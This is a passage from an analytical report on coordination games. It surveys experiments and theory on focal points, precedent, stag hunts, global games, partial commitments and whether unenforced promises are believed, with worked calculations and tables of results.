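Rival agreements usually also favour different people. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that this can destroy a focal point even when the difference is tiny. They asked subjects to imagine a game, with no real money at stake, in which two players each chose between the Sears Tower and a less famous building in Chicago and won money only if they chose the same one. When matching at either building paid each player $100, 90 per cent of 60 subjects chose the Sears Tower, which gives two of them an 82 per cent chance of matching. When one player would get an extra dollar at one building and the other player would get it at the other building, only 60 per cent of 99 subjects chose the Sears Tower, so a pair would match only about half the time.

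They also ran games for real money, in which the options were simply labelled X and Y. *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (Van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) repeated these games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. The table shows how often two players would match if everyone in the first role were paired with everyone in the second.

| Payoffs when the players match | Crawford and colleagues | Van Elten and Penczynski |
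|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.1 | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 47% | 50% |

Tossing coins would give 50 per cent. In both experiments, the smallest inequality caused nearly all the harm, and larger inequalities added none.

The second experiment also shows why. Subjects played in teams of two, and the computer randomly picked one member's final choice as the team's. A written message was a subject's only chance to win her teammate over, so she had good reason to explain her thinking in it. With equal payoffs, most simply said that X was the obvious choice. With unequal payoffs, hardly any of the subjects who reasoned about the other side mentioned the labels. At least three quarters of these subjects began by assuming that people go for their own higher payoff, but they drew different conclusions. Some proposed insisting on their own better option and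 others proposed giving way, though the two sides fail to coordinate if both insist or both give way. One subject wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in", referring to the four euro cents that the smallest payoff difference was worth.

These results bear on the premise that each outsider expects the others to reason as she does. Some theorists think people find focal points by "team reasoning", where each asks what the group should do and then does her part. Others describe players who guess what an unthinking person would do and reply to that, or reply to the reply, and so on. Team reasoners can coordinate easily if they find the same rule, while the other players need to stop at compatible steps. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found that people are more likely to look for what is best for all if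 that outcome also gives the players more equal payoffs than the alternatives. In the threshold game everyone gets 10 if everyone joins, which favours joining. An agreement that gives insiders 12 and outsiders 8 would still be better for everyone than getting 6 each, but once somebody proposes 8 for insiders and 12 for outsiders, neither proposal is an obvious choice.

One part of the replication came out differently. In a game with three slices of a pie, one of them coloured differently, and equal payoffs, pairs matched 89 per cent of the time in the original experiment but only 44 per cent in the replication. Van Elten and Penczynski had marked the slices with the symbols $, # and §, and many subjects chose the dollar slice rather than the coloured one. They doubt that the meaning of the dollar sign mattered much, since few subjects mentioned it, but this small change in presentation apparently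 gave subjects two slices to coordinate on instead of one.

People who play repeatedly can get around this kind of conflict. *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs played 20 rounds. They could coordinate on an outcome that favoured one player, one that favoured the other, or a compromise that paid each player 100. The unequal outcomes always paid 300 in total, split 250 to 50, 220 to 80 or 180 to 120. With the most unequal split, pairs coordinated least often overall and were more inclined to settle on the compromise, although it paid a third less in total. The most common solution at every level of inequality was to take turns, which gives both players 150 on average. Rival groups that decide only once can't take turns, so the compromise may be the best they can do.

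### Precedent

People can also base their expectations on what others did last time. *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2014) describes a 1991 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. In each round, the members of a group chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and each player earned more the closer her number was to the group's median. The game has seven equilibria, in each of which everyone chooses the same number. Whatever the median was in the first round, it stayed there in later rounds. This suggests that even a brief agreement can have a lasting effect if it changes what people do in the first round, because they may follow that precedent afterward.

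Precedents sometimes carry over to a different game. In an experiment by Devetag, groups that had reached the efficient outcome in a critical-mass game usually reached it in a later weakest-link game. Knez and Camerer found that success in a weakest-link game led to more cooperation in a later prisoner's dilemma.

Duffy and Fehr tested whether this works in repeated games with no known end. They put 140 students in groups of ten and paired them at random within each group every round. If both players cooperated, each got 20 cents, and if both defected, each got 10. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got nothing and the defector got an amount that the experimenters varied. The game was a stag hunt when that amount was 10 or 15 cents, and a prisoner's dilemma when it was 25 or 30. After every round, a die roll gave the sequence a five-in-six chance of continuing. The experimenters changed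 the lone defector's payoff after about 30 rounds and changed it back after about another 30.

Groups often learned to cooperate in the stag hunt, but this never carried over to the dilemma. General defection sometimes carried over, in both directions, but players usually adapted to the new payoffs, and their stated beliefs about how many of the other nine would cooperate changed too. Because the game was repeated, universal cooperation was an equilibrium in the dilemma as well, supported by the threat that one defection would spread through the group. The result therefore can't be explained by cooperation being impossible there. A good record in a game where players only had to overcome fear seems to be a poor basis for predicting what they will do when they are tempted to defect. A partial agreement that worked in the first kind of game may thus be of little use in the second.

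### Is the safe choice the focal one?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”*, argues that people will normally expect one another to play safe. ("Schelling choice" is the forum's term for a focal point, and the rabbit takes the place of the hare.) The post describes a common frustration in which someone sees a plan that would benefit everyone if everyone took part, starts to carry it out, and gets angry when the others don't follow. He had assumed they all knew it was time to hunt stag, but nobody had agreed to anything.

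The post borrows an example from Duncan Sabien in which five hunters share everything they catch. Hunting stag costs each hunter 5, and a stag is worth 50, but it escapes unless all five hunt it. Hunting rabbit costs 1, and each rabbit is worth 3. The hunters gain 5 each if they all hunt stag and 2 each if they all hunt rabbit. If one hunts rabbit while the other four hunt stag, he loses 0.4 and they lose 4.4 each. A stag hunter who started with savings of 5 would be left with 0.6, which is too little to hunt even rabbits again.

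With these numbers, hunting stag is the better choice for a hunter if she thinks there is at least a 46 per cent chance that all four of the others will do the same. To reach that chance when the four decide independently, each must be about 82 per cent likely to hunt stag. The calculation leaves out the danger of running out of savings, which makes the poorer hunters even more cautious. A richer hunter who understands their position has reason to be cautious too.

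The post concludes that anyone who wants others to hunt stag should first create common knowledge that the plan is worthwhile and that everyone is on board. It suggests asking for commitments beforehand and going ahead only if people make them. It also objects to calling the rabbit hunters defectors, because they may never have promised anything. In this report, defecting means not taking the action set out in an agreement, so it includes people who have broken no promise.

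This is sensible practical advice, but the argument doesn't show that the safe choice is the focal one. Hunting rabbit is safe because a player can do it without expecting anything in particular of the others, which doesn't mean that everyone expects everyone to hunt rabbit. The author's evidence is mostly from experience, including disagreements at the office about how to run meetings. In the stag hunts that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, everyone ended up hunting stag in some sessions and nobody did in others, so neither choice can be focal everywhere.

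An experiment on voting suggests that either choice can become focal in the same game. In *Group Play in Games and the Role of Consent in Network Formation*, Charness and Jackson (2006) had pairs of people play a stag hunt against other pairs. If both pairs hunted stag, each person got 9. If only one did, its members got 1 each. Members of a pair that hunted hare got 8 each whatever the other pair did. A player deciding alone should therefore hunt stag only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that the other side will too, which makes hare much the safer choice. The members of each pair voted without talking. Under one rule, a single vote for stag was enough, and under the other, stag required both votes. Both pairs always played under the same rule and knew it. The 96 participants played each version for 15 rounds with the same people.

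| Rule | Votes for stag | Both pairs hunt stag | Only one does | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough for stag | 72.7% | 86.1% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Stag needs both votes | 31.7% | 12.8% | 6.9% | 80.3% |

Part of the difference in outcomes is mechanical. If everyone had voted by tossing a coin, both pairs would have hunted stag 56 per cent of the time under the first rule, where one vote was enough, and 6 per cent under the second, where stag needed both votes. But the rule also changed how people voted. When stag needed both votes, support for it fell from 44 per cent in the first five rounds to 26 per cent in the last five. When one vote was enough, support rose slightly, from 71 to 74 per cent. The payoffs seem to have mattered little by comparison, since people were about as reluctant to vote for hare when hare needed both votes as they were to vote for stag when stag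 needed both.

Charness and Jackson explain this by what each pair expects of the other. If one vote is enough for stag, the other pair will hunt hare only if both its members vote for hare, so even a small chance of a stray vote for stag makes stag the better guess. If stag needs both votes, one nervous member can stop it, and everybody knows that. Charness and Jackson admit they hadn't predicted the result and developed the formal version of this explanation afterwards, so the experiment is not an independent test of it.

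Outsiders to a partial agreement may therefore care how its members make decisions as well as what they have announced. They have reason to expect that somebody will call off the joint action if any one member can, even if every member says she is in favour, and to expect the action to go ahead if one member's call is enough to start it. In the experiment, however, the members of each pair always received the same payoff. A rule that lets one member commit all the others would be much harder to agree on in an alliance whose members bear different costs.

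## How a committed group changes the risk for everyone else

An outsider in the threshold game may think the others will probably join and still not be sure enough to join herself. If she joins and fewer than five of the others do, she gets 0 instead of 6. She knows the rules and the payoffs, so her only risk is strategic risk, which comes from not knowing what the others will choose. When some players bind themselves to join, this risk falls for everyone else, even if the committed group is smaller than the tipping size.

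### Critical beliefs

A player's critical belief is the probability of success at which joining and defecting are equally good for her. It equals L/(L + G), where L is what she loses by joining an attempt that fails and G is what she gains by joining one that succeeds, both compared with defecting. She should join if she thinks the probability of success is higher than this. The critical belief is 3/4 in Skyrms's stag hunt and 6/(6 + 4), or 60 per cent, in the threshold game. The contribution game has no critical belief because defecting is dominant.

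In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two standards for choosing among equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player gets more in it than in any other. In a stag hunt, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better when the other player is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, so stag is risk-dominant only if its critical belief is below one half. The two standards conflict in Skyrms's game, where stag is payoff-dominant but hare is risk-dominant.

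Neither standard predicts people's behaviour well. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 of the 18 stag hunts that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, and stag was risk-dominant in only two. By the eighth round, most subjects were hunting stag in those two games, but everyone was also hunting stag in some sessions where it was not risk-dominant. In a further experiment, subjects played 16 different stag hunts at once. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to hunt stag. The critical belief was a better guide, since subjects hunted stag more often when it was lower. A payment method designed to make subjects neutral towards gambles did not change their behaviour, so an ordinary dislike of gambling doesn't seem to explain their caution.

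### What each commitment adds

A commitment leaves an outsider's critical belief at 60 per cent, but she can reach it with less confidence in the other outsiders. Suppose she thinks each of them will join independently with probability q. If four players have committed, there are five other outsiders, and she needs at least one of them to join. The probability that all five defect is (1 − q)⁵, which must be at most 0.4, so q must be at least about 0.17.

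If only three players have committed, she needs at least two of the six other outsiders to join. The attempt fails if fewer than two do, which has probability (1 − q)⁶ + 6q(1 − q)⁵. That probability falls to 0.4 when q is about 0.31. With c players committed, she needs at least 5 − c of the other 9 − c outsiders, and the same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Players committed | Other outsiders she needs | Required q |
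|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Each further commitment lowers the required q by more than the one before. The first lowers it by 0.06 and the fifth by 0.17.

### Global games

An outsider can't learn q from the table. The other outsiders are also unsure what she will do, so a small doubt about one player can become a reason to doubt everyone. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". In the early 1990s the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a way to work out where such doubts end, using what they called global games.

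The simplest example in *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) has two players who each decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests, and θ − 1 if not. Investing is dominant if θ is above 1, and not investing is dominant if θ is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1 and both players know it exactly, there are two equilibria.

Suppose each player sees θ with a small private error. A player who sees a number below 0 stays out. A player who sees a number just above 0 thinks there is about an even chance that the other saw something lower and will stay out. She therefore expects to lose about one half by investing, so she stays out too. Both players can work this out, so the same argument applies to a slightly higher number, and so on upwards. A matching argument starts above 1 and works downwards, and the two meet at one half.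 However small the errors are, a player therefore invests if she sees more than one half, which is also where investing becomes risk-dominant.

The method also works for the threshold game. Suppose the old technology is worth a slightly different amount to each player, usually around 6, though it could be worth more than 10 or less than 0 to everyone. No player knows how her amount compares with the others'. Consider a borderline player, who would join if the old technology were worth any less to her and defect if it were worth any more. The others use the same cutoff, so those who value the old technology less than she does will join. As far as she can tell, she is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth, so the number of others who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Five of these ten numbers are large enough for success, so joining is worth 5 to her on average.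 Joining and defecting are worth the same to a borderline player, so the cutoff must be 5. When the old technology is worth about 6, everyone therefore defects.

Morris and Shin (2002) prove the corresponding result for a very large population in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*. The borderline player treats every share of joiners as equally likely, however small the private differences become. As the differences shrink, she knows more about how much the others value the alternative, but everyone's values also move closer together at the same rate, so she still has no idea where she ranks.

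If c players are committed, where c is at most five, only the other 10 − c are unsure of their rank. For each of these outsiders, the number of other outsiders who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 − c. Five of those 10 − c possible numbers bring success, so the chance of success is 5/(10 − c). The next table compares this with the chance if each of the other outsiders tossed a coin to decide.

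| Players committed | Chance of success with coin tosses | Chance if every number is equally likely | Expected payoff from joining in the latter case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 64% | 56% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 77% | 62.5% | 6.25 |
| 3 | 89% | 71% | 7.1 |
| 4 | 97% | 83% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 10 |

Two commitments thus change the prediction from everyone defecting to everyone joining, even though the tipping size is five. One commitment would be enough if each outsider decided by an independent coin toss, because independent tosses tend to cancel out. Two are needed because whatever makes one outsider hesitate is likely to make the others hesitate too.

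If the prediction is wrong and nobody follows, the two committed players get 0 each while the other eight get 6 each. The two stand to gain 4 each or lose 6 each, so they should commit only if they are at least 60 per cent sure that enough others will follow. The total for all ten rises by 40 or falls by 12, so the attempt is worthwhile for the group if the chance of success is above 23 per cent. If the chance is between 23 and 60 per cent, the group gains on average but the two who commit lose, unless somebody compensates them for a failure. They also face worse odds than an outsider who joins, because she is certain of her own participation. If each of the eight outsiders joined with probability 0.41, just enough to make joining worthwhile for any one of them, the two would succeed only 43 per cent of the time.

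Commitments by a few players do much less when people have a lot to lose and little to gain. In a 2000 lecture, the economist Larry Summers asked his audience to imagine that each of them had lent him $10 and would earn $1 if he stayed solvent. Those who withdrew would break even, and those who stayed would lose their $10 if he went bankrupt. Summers thought that everyone staying was a fairly robust equilibrium if he would remain solvent unless more than a third of them withdrew.

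Morris and Shin show that global games predict that lenders will withdraw when they could lose much more than they could gain by staying. Suppose a borrower needs at least two thirds of his lenders to stay in order to remain solvent. A lender who risks $10 to earn $1 needs to be 91 per cent sure that enough others will stay, but if every share of lenders staying is equally likely, the chance of reaching two thirds is only one third. By the same calculation, about 63 per cent of the lenders would have to bind themselves before the rest could be expected to stay, which is nearly the two thirds that would keep the borrower solvent anyway. A pledge by a few depositors would therefore do little for a shaky bank.

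A single outcome may not be so predictable, because the argument depends on differences in people's private information, and people also share information. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list the criticism that everyone can see things like market prices and coordinate on them, which brings back several equilibria. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, find that more patterns of behaviour become equilibria in their coordination games when each player thinks it more likely that the others have seen exactly what she has. Both larger and smaller bank runs then become possible. They mention the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which some observers blame on depositors reading the same things on Twitter.

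The experimental evidence is mixed as well. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites experiments from 2009 and 2014 as strong support for the approach. But in *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, private uncertainty about payoffs affected subjects less than uncertainty about how many people were playing, and their behaviour was further from the theory. Together with the gradual pattern that Dal Bó and colleagues found, this suggests treating the table as a guide to how much each commitment helps, rather than as a prediction that eight real people will change their minds at exactly the second one.

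### One large player

Several players who commit together resemble one large player. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) models a large trader among many small ones who can attack a currency whose exchange rate the government has fixed. Traders attack by borrowing the currency and selling it, which has a cost but pays off if the fixed rate collapses. The rate collapses if a large enough share of all the traders' funds is used in the attack, and that share is higher for a stronger economy. Every trader has nearly exact private information about the economy's strength, though the large trader's may be much more or much less exact than the others'.

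Their formulas apply to a case close to the threshold game. Suppose the large trader controls a fifth of the funds and attacking costs 60 per cent of the prize, which makes the critical belief 60 per cent. The table shows the largest share of funds that an attack can require and still succeed.

| | Large trader much better informed | Large trader much worse informed |
|---|---|---|
| No large trader | 40% | 40% |
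| Everyone acts at once | 52% | 40% |
| Others see him attack first | 100% | 52% |
| Others see him hold back | 0% | 32% |

If he is much worse informed, the small traders learn nothing about the economy from his attack, but they know that a fifth of the funds is already in. The commitments counted earlier also work only through their size. (In the threshold game, which requires 60 per cent, two players in ten were enough to bring in the rest because each outsider counts herself towards the six. A small trader here is too small to affect the outcome.) If he is much better informed, the others follow him blindly, and the size of his funds no longer matters. A small group that everyone believes to be well informed could therefore influence outsiders far more than its numbers would suggest. The last row shows the drawback, which is that outsiders who see such a group hold back will hold back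 too.

In the model, the large trader chooses to attack first. The small traders all wait to see what he does, because none of them can influence the others by acting early and they lose nothing by waiting. Since they all wait, he would learn nothing by waiting too, and he gains if his attack encourages them to attack.

Corsetti and colleagues note that a real trader may prefer to buy and sell quietly, so that prices don't move against him. They also assume that he wants the attack to succeed. A pension fund with large holdings in the country might not want that, even if it would join an attack that looked likely to work, and its presence could then make attacks rarer. The results are clearest when everyone's information is nearly exact. When it is less exact, whether a large trader makes a collapse more likely can't be determined from the formulas.

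### Whose participation is worth paying for

Someone who wants a project to succeed may be able to pay only some of the players to join. One approach, based on Heal and Kunreuther's critical coalitions, is to pay a group enough to join even if nobody else does. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, look for smaller payments that change the risk just enough for the project to succeed.

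The analysis starts with two players and a project that succeeds only if both invest. Each player's critical belief is her cost divided by her benefit from success, and both investing is risk-dominant if the two critical beliefs add up to no more than 100 per cent. If investing costs each player 6, and success is worth 8 to Ann and 20 to Beth, their critical beliefs are 75 and 30 per cent, which is 5 points too many. It costs less to pay Ann than Beth, even though Beth is much closer to investing. Taking 5 points off Ann's critical belief costs 0.4, while taking 5 points off Beth's costs 1. Making either of them willing to invest alone would cost 6.

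Ann is the better person to pay because she cares less about the outcome. Beth's investment would do little to persuade Ann to invest, so paying Ann is cheaper. Beth has a lot to gain from success, so she becomes much more likely to invest once Ann is more likely to.

In a large population, Sákovics and Steiner find that payments should go to the players whose investment has the largest effect on the outcome relative to what they gain from success. They cite shopping malls, where developers give large rent discounts to well-known department stores. These stores bring customers to the other shops but depend little on the customers those shops attract. A player's cost of investing, the size of her group and the accuracy of her information do not affect whether she should be paid. Every player here is too small to influence the others by acting first, so the finding about information does not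 contradict the model of the large trader.

The players in the threshold game are all alike, so only the amount paid matters. With nobody committed, the borderline player expects 5 from joining and 6 from defecting. A publicly announced payment of slightly more than 1 to everyone who joins would make up the difference, at a total cost of a little over 10 if all ten join. Paying five players 6 each to form a tipping group costs 30. The small payments work because one player's subsidy makes a second more willing to join, which makes the first more willing still. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, calls this an "unraveling effect". The small payments cost less because they leave some of the risk in place, whereas the tipping group brings in the others even if they expect one another to defect.

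### When one defector spoils the result

In the threshold game the attempt can succeed despite four defectors, but the risk is much greater when a single defector can make it fail. The best-known experiment on this case is the minimum-effort game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), which was run with students in Texas. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. She received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in her group, minus 10 cents times her own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The game has seven equilibria, one for each effort that everyone might choose.

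After each round the players learned the lowest effort in their group. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what happened:

| Group | Cost of each unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 10 cents | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| The same people | nothing | 84% chose effort 7 at once, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round |
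| The same people, cost restored | 10 cents | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | 10 cents | no clear trend |
| Fixed pairs | 10 cents | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so it predicts effort 7 in all of these cases, but the large groups did almost the opposite. Their members evidently understood the game, because nearly all of them chose 7 when effort was free.

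The larger the group, the more confident a player must be in each of the others before she chooses high effort. Suppose players choose only between 7 and 1. Compared with choosing 1, choosing 7 gains a player 60 cents if everyone else also chooses 7 and loses her 60 cents otherwise, so she needs at least a 50 per cent chance that all the others choose 7. That means being 50 per cent sure of a single partner, but about 95 per cent sure of each of fifteen others if they choose independently. Crawford adds that in a large group, even one player switching to the lowest effort makes it the best choice for everyone else, so a group that starts with varied efforts drifts downwards.

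Fixed pairs may have done better partly because players kept the same partner, and not only because the groups were small. A player in a fixed pair can choose high effort now to encourage her partner to do the same later, which makes little sense if she gets a new partner every round. The changing pairs were just as small, but they didn't settle on high effort.

The experiment had no committed players, but it suggests that a binding commitment in a game like this would shrink the group to the people who are still free to choose. If fourteen of the sixteen people had bound themselves to choose 7, the other two would have been playing a two-person game. If the fourteen had only promised to choose 7, each player would still have had to worry about the other fifteen.

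Commitments have to cover most of the group before they help much. In the weakest-link version of the contribution game, a player who joins gains 22 if all the others join and loses 8 otherwise, so her critical belief is 27 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the threshold game. If every possible number of other joiners is equally likely, the chance that all of them join is 1 in 10 with nobody committed and 1 in 4 with six committed. It exceeds 27 per cent only once seven players have committed, and those seven lose a total of 56 if any of the remaining three defects.

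Making it temporarily cheaper to join is no substitute for a committed group. When effort was free, almost everyone in the large groups chose 7 and saw the others do the same for several rounds. Once effort cost 10 cents again, most of them dropped to the lowest level even faster than they had the first time.

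## Whether an unenforced agreement should be believed

Suppose six players in the threshold game promise to join, but nothing holds them to it. Game theorists have often regarded such an agreement as self-enforcing, because no member gains by breaking it if the others keep it. Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a player may make the same promise whether or not she means to keep it, in which case the others have no reason to believe her.

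### Aumann's argument

In Aumann's example, two players each choose between taking a risk and playing safe:

| | Other takes the risk | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the risk** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Play safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both players take the risk and one where both play safe, and both players prefer the first. Compared with playing safe, a player who takes the risk gains 1 if the other player also takes it and loses 7 if the other plays safe. Her critical belief, the probability of the other player taking the risk at which she is indifferent between the two choices, is therefore 7/8.

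Suppose Ann and Bob agree beforehand to take the risk. Ann wants Bob to take it whether or not she means to do so herself. If she takes the risk, his taking it too gets her 9 instead of 0, and if she plays safe, it gets her 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise in either case, so Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". If Bob was 60 per cent sure before they spoke that she would take the risk, he should still be 60 per cent sure afterwards, and he should play safe.

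The argument persuaded Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes him writing in 1995 that he would now choose among equilibria by risk dominance alone.

Aumann's conclusion depends on a player who plays safe getting more if the other takes the risk. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever her partner does, so she gains nothing by luring him into hunting stag. Likewise, a defector in the threshold game gets 6 however many others join. But suppose the old technology became worth 7 once the new one had six users, perhaps because the old one was less crowded. A player who meant to keep the old technology would then want the others to switch, so she would have a reason to promise to switch too.

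### Two tests of a promise

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin distinguish two properties of messages. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if she wants him to believe it only when it is true. In Aumann's game, a promise to take the risk is self-committing, because a speaker who has convinced her listener gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. It is not self-signalling, because she wants him to believe it even if she means to break it.

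In the contribution game, a promise to join isn't self-committing, because defecting is dominant. In the threshold game, it is self-committing if enough others will join. A player who means to defect in that game neither gains nor loses by promising to join, so a slight dislike of lying would be enough to keep her honest. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, count promises as self-signalling even when the speaker is indifferent in this way.

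Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument was strong but suspected that talk would often work anyway. If a speaker expects the listener to believe her, she does best by keeping her word, and a listener who expects her to keep it does best by believing her. If she expects him to ignore her, she does best by playing safe, so he is right to ignore her. Charness notes that both sets of expectations are internally consistent, so theory alone isn't enough to predict which people will act on.

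Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters when the speaker decides what to do. If she decides before speaking, her promise can only be an attempt to influence the listener, and in that case Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling. He thought the matter less clear if she speaks first and decides afterwards.

An agreement may also change what people expect without revealing anything about their intentions. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, attribute to Farrell the view that announcing an equilibrium makes it a focal point. Vincent Crawford has suggested that talk can reassure the listener. Ann and Bob may both be willing to take the risk and hesitate only because each doubts that the other is willing. Agreeing can help if it reduces this doubt, even though an insincere player would have agreed too. But in Aumann's game, the reassurance must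 be strong enough to make each player at least 7/8 sure that the other will take the risk.

### Experiments with pairs

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) ran an early test with a game in which playing safe always paid 800 points. Taking the risk together paid each player 1,000, and taking it alone paid nothing. A player who plays safe in this game doesn't care what the other does, so Aumann's argument doesn't apply. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pair took the risk together when neither player could send a message. When one player could, 53 per cent of pairs did, and when both could, 90 per cent did.

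Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared this game with one like Aumann's, in which playing safe paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if he didn't. In Manchester, 160 subjects each played ten rounds of one of the games, with a different partner each round. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on their computers.

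Players promised to take the risk about equally often in the two games, but they kept their promises far more often in the first. When both players promised, both took the risk in 137 of 148 cases in the first game but in only 32 of 130 in the second. Talking raised the share of all pairs who took the risk together from 2 to 70 per cent in the first game, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent in the second. It also led more players in the second game to take the risk alone. The average payoff, calculated from these results, rose from 684 to 886 points in the first game but fell slightly in the second, from 649 to 638.

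Clark and colleagues added a third game, in which a player who plays safe gets 900 if the other also plays safe and 700 otherwise, so a promise to take the risk is fully self-signalling. Players mostly kept such promises, but only about half of their messages were promises to take the risk. Many used messages to agree on playing safe, which paid nearly as much as the 1,000 each would get if both took the risk. Credible promises therefore don't guarantee the better outcome, because players may agree on the worse one instead.

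Charness tested Aumann's argument with students in Barcelona and got almost the opposite result. One player in each pair marked a slip of paper to show what she intended to play, and then both players chose. Charness used three sets of payoffs, with critical beliefs of 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8, and in all three a player who meant to play safe could gain by lying. Even so, 95 per cent of senders promised to take the risk, and after such a promise both players took it in 282 of 315 cases. Without messages, both players took the risk in only 16 per cent of pairs.

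He then tested Farrell's idea about timing by having senders choose before they wrote their messages, and the receivers knew this. Senders still promised to take the risk 82 per cent of the time, but they had chosen to in only 57 per cent of those cases. In two of the six groups of players nearly everyone took the risk, in two nearly everyone soon played safe, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. The order of choice and message clearly mattered, although the sender's incentives were the same in theory. With only six groups, however, it is hard to say whether messages sent after the choice were better than none.

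The table gives the share of pairs in which both players took the risk. The first two rows for Charness use the payoffs with a critical belief of 6/7.

| Experiment | Who sends messages | Can a player who plays safe gain by lying? | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and co-authors | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and co-authors | Both | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | Both | No | 2% | 70% |
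| Clark and colleagues, second game | Both | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, message before choice | One player | Yes | 13% | 88% |
| Charness, choice before message | One player | Yes | 13% | 38% |
| Charness, second Manchester game | One player | Yes | – | 84% |

All three experiments found that talk makes people more willing to take the risk, but their results disagree for Aumann's kind of game. The payoffs don't explain the disagreement, because Charness got his usual result with the same payoffs that Clark and colleagues had used (last row). He mentions several other differences, though nobody has established which of them mattered. His subjects wrote by hand instead of using a computer, only one player in each pair sent a message, and students in Barcelona may have expected more honesty of one another than students in Manchester did.

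Both results make sense given how the players behaved. In Barcelona, senders who wrote before choosing kept 94 per cent of their promises to take the risk, which is above all the critical beliefs, so receivers did well to trust them. In Manchester, players of the second game kept their word only half the time even when both had promised, and their partners needed to be 7/8 sure that they would. The best policy there was to promise to take the risk and then play safe. These are the two consistent sets of beliefs that Farrell and Rabin's reply allows, and a group that starts with either has little reason to leave it.

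Promises seem to have less effect in a prisoner's dilemma, but how much less is uncertain. Charness also had subjects play one, and 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate but only seven of them did. This suggests that a written promise did not by itself make people feel bound. Duffy and Feltovich, whose senders used computers, found more cooperation in a dilemma where defecting gained less. It rose from 22 per cent without messages to 40 per cent with them. Letting one player see what the other had done in the previous round with somebody else raised cooperation by the same amount. In a stag hunt, 51 per cent of pairs made the same choice without any information, 67 per cent did when one player saw the other's last action, and 84 per cent did with messages. A promise was thus more useful than a record of past behaviour in the stag hunt, where the speaker had reason to keep it.

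### Promises in larger groups

When more than two players make an agreement, each must judge several promises at once. Suppose some of the players in the threshold game promise to join, and everyone expects the outsiders to defect. A member should keep her promise if she is at least 60 per cent sure that five other members will keep theirs. The table shows how likely each of the other members must be to keep their promise for her to be that sure, if they decide independently.

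| Members who promise | Others who must keep their word | Required reliability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 of 5 | 90% |
| 7 | 5 of 6 | 78% |
| 8 | 5 of 7 | 68% |
| 9 | 5 of 8 | 60% |
| 10 | 5 of 9 | 54% |

Six members are enough if their agreement binds them, but if it doesn't, adding a seventh and eighth lowers the required reliability from 90 to 68 per cent. In the first Manchester game, as in the threshold game, a defector gains nothing by deceiving anyone, and players kept 96 per cent of their promises when both had promised. A group of only six could survive at that rate, though pairs may be more reliable than larger groups.

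Blume and Ortmann tested messages in groups of nine, using the minimum-effort game described earlier and a version in which earnings depended on the group's median effort. In groups with messages, each player could announce a number from 1 to 7 before choosing in each round, and everyone saw how many had announced each number. After eight rounds of the median game, most players were choosing 7 in seven of the eight groups with messages and two of the eight without. In the minimum-effort game, most were choosing 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and none of the four without.

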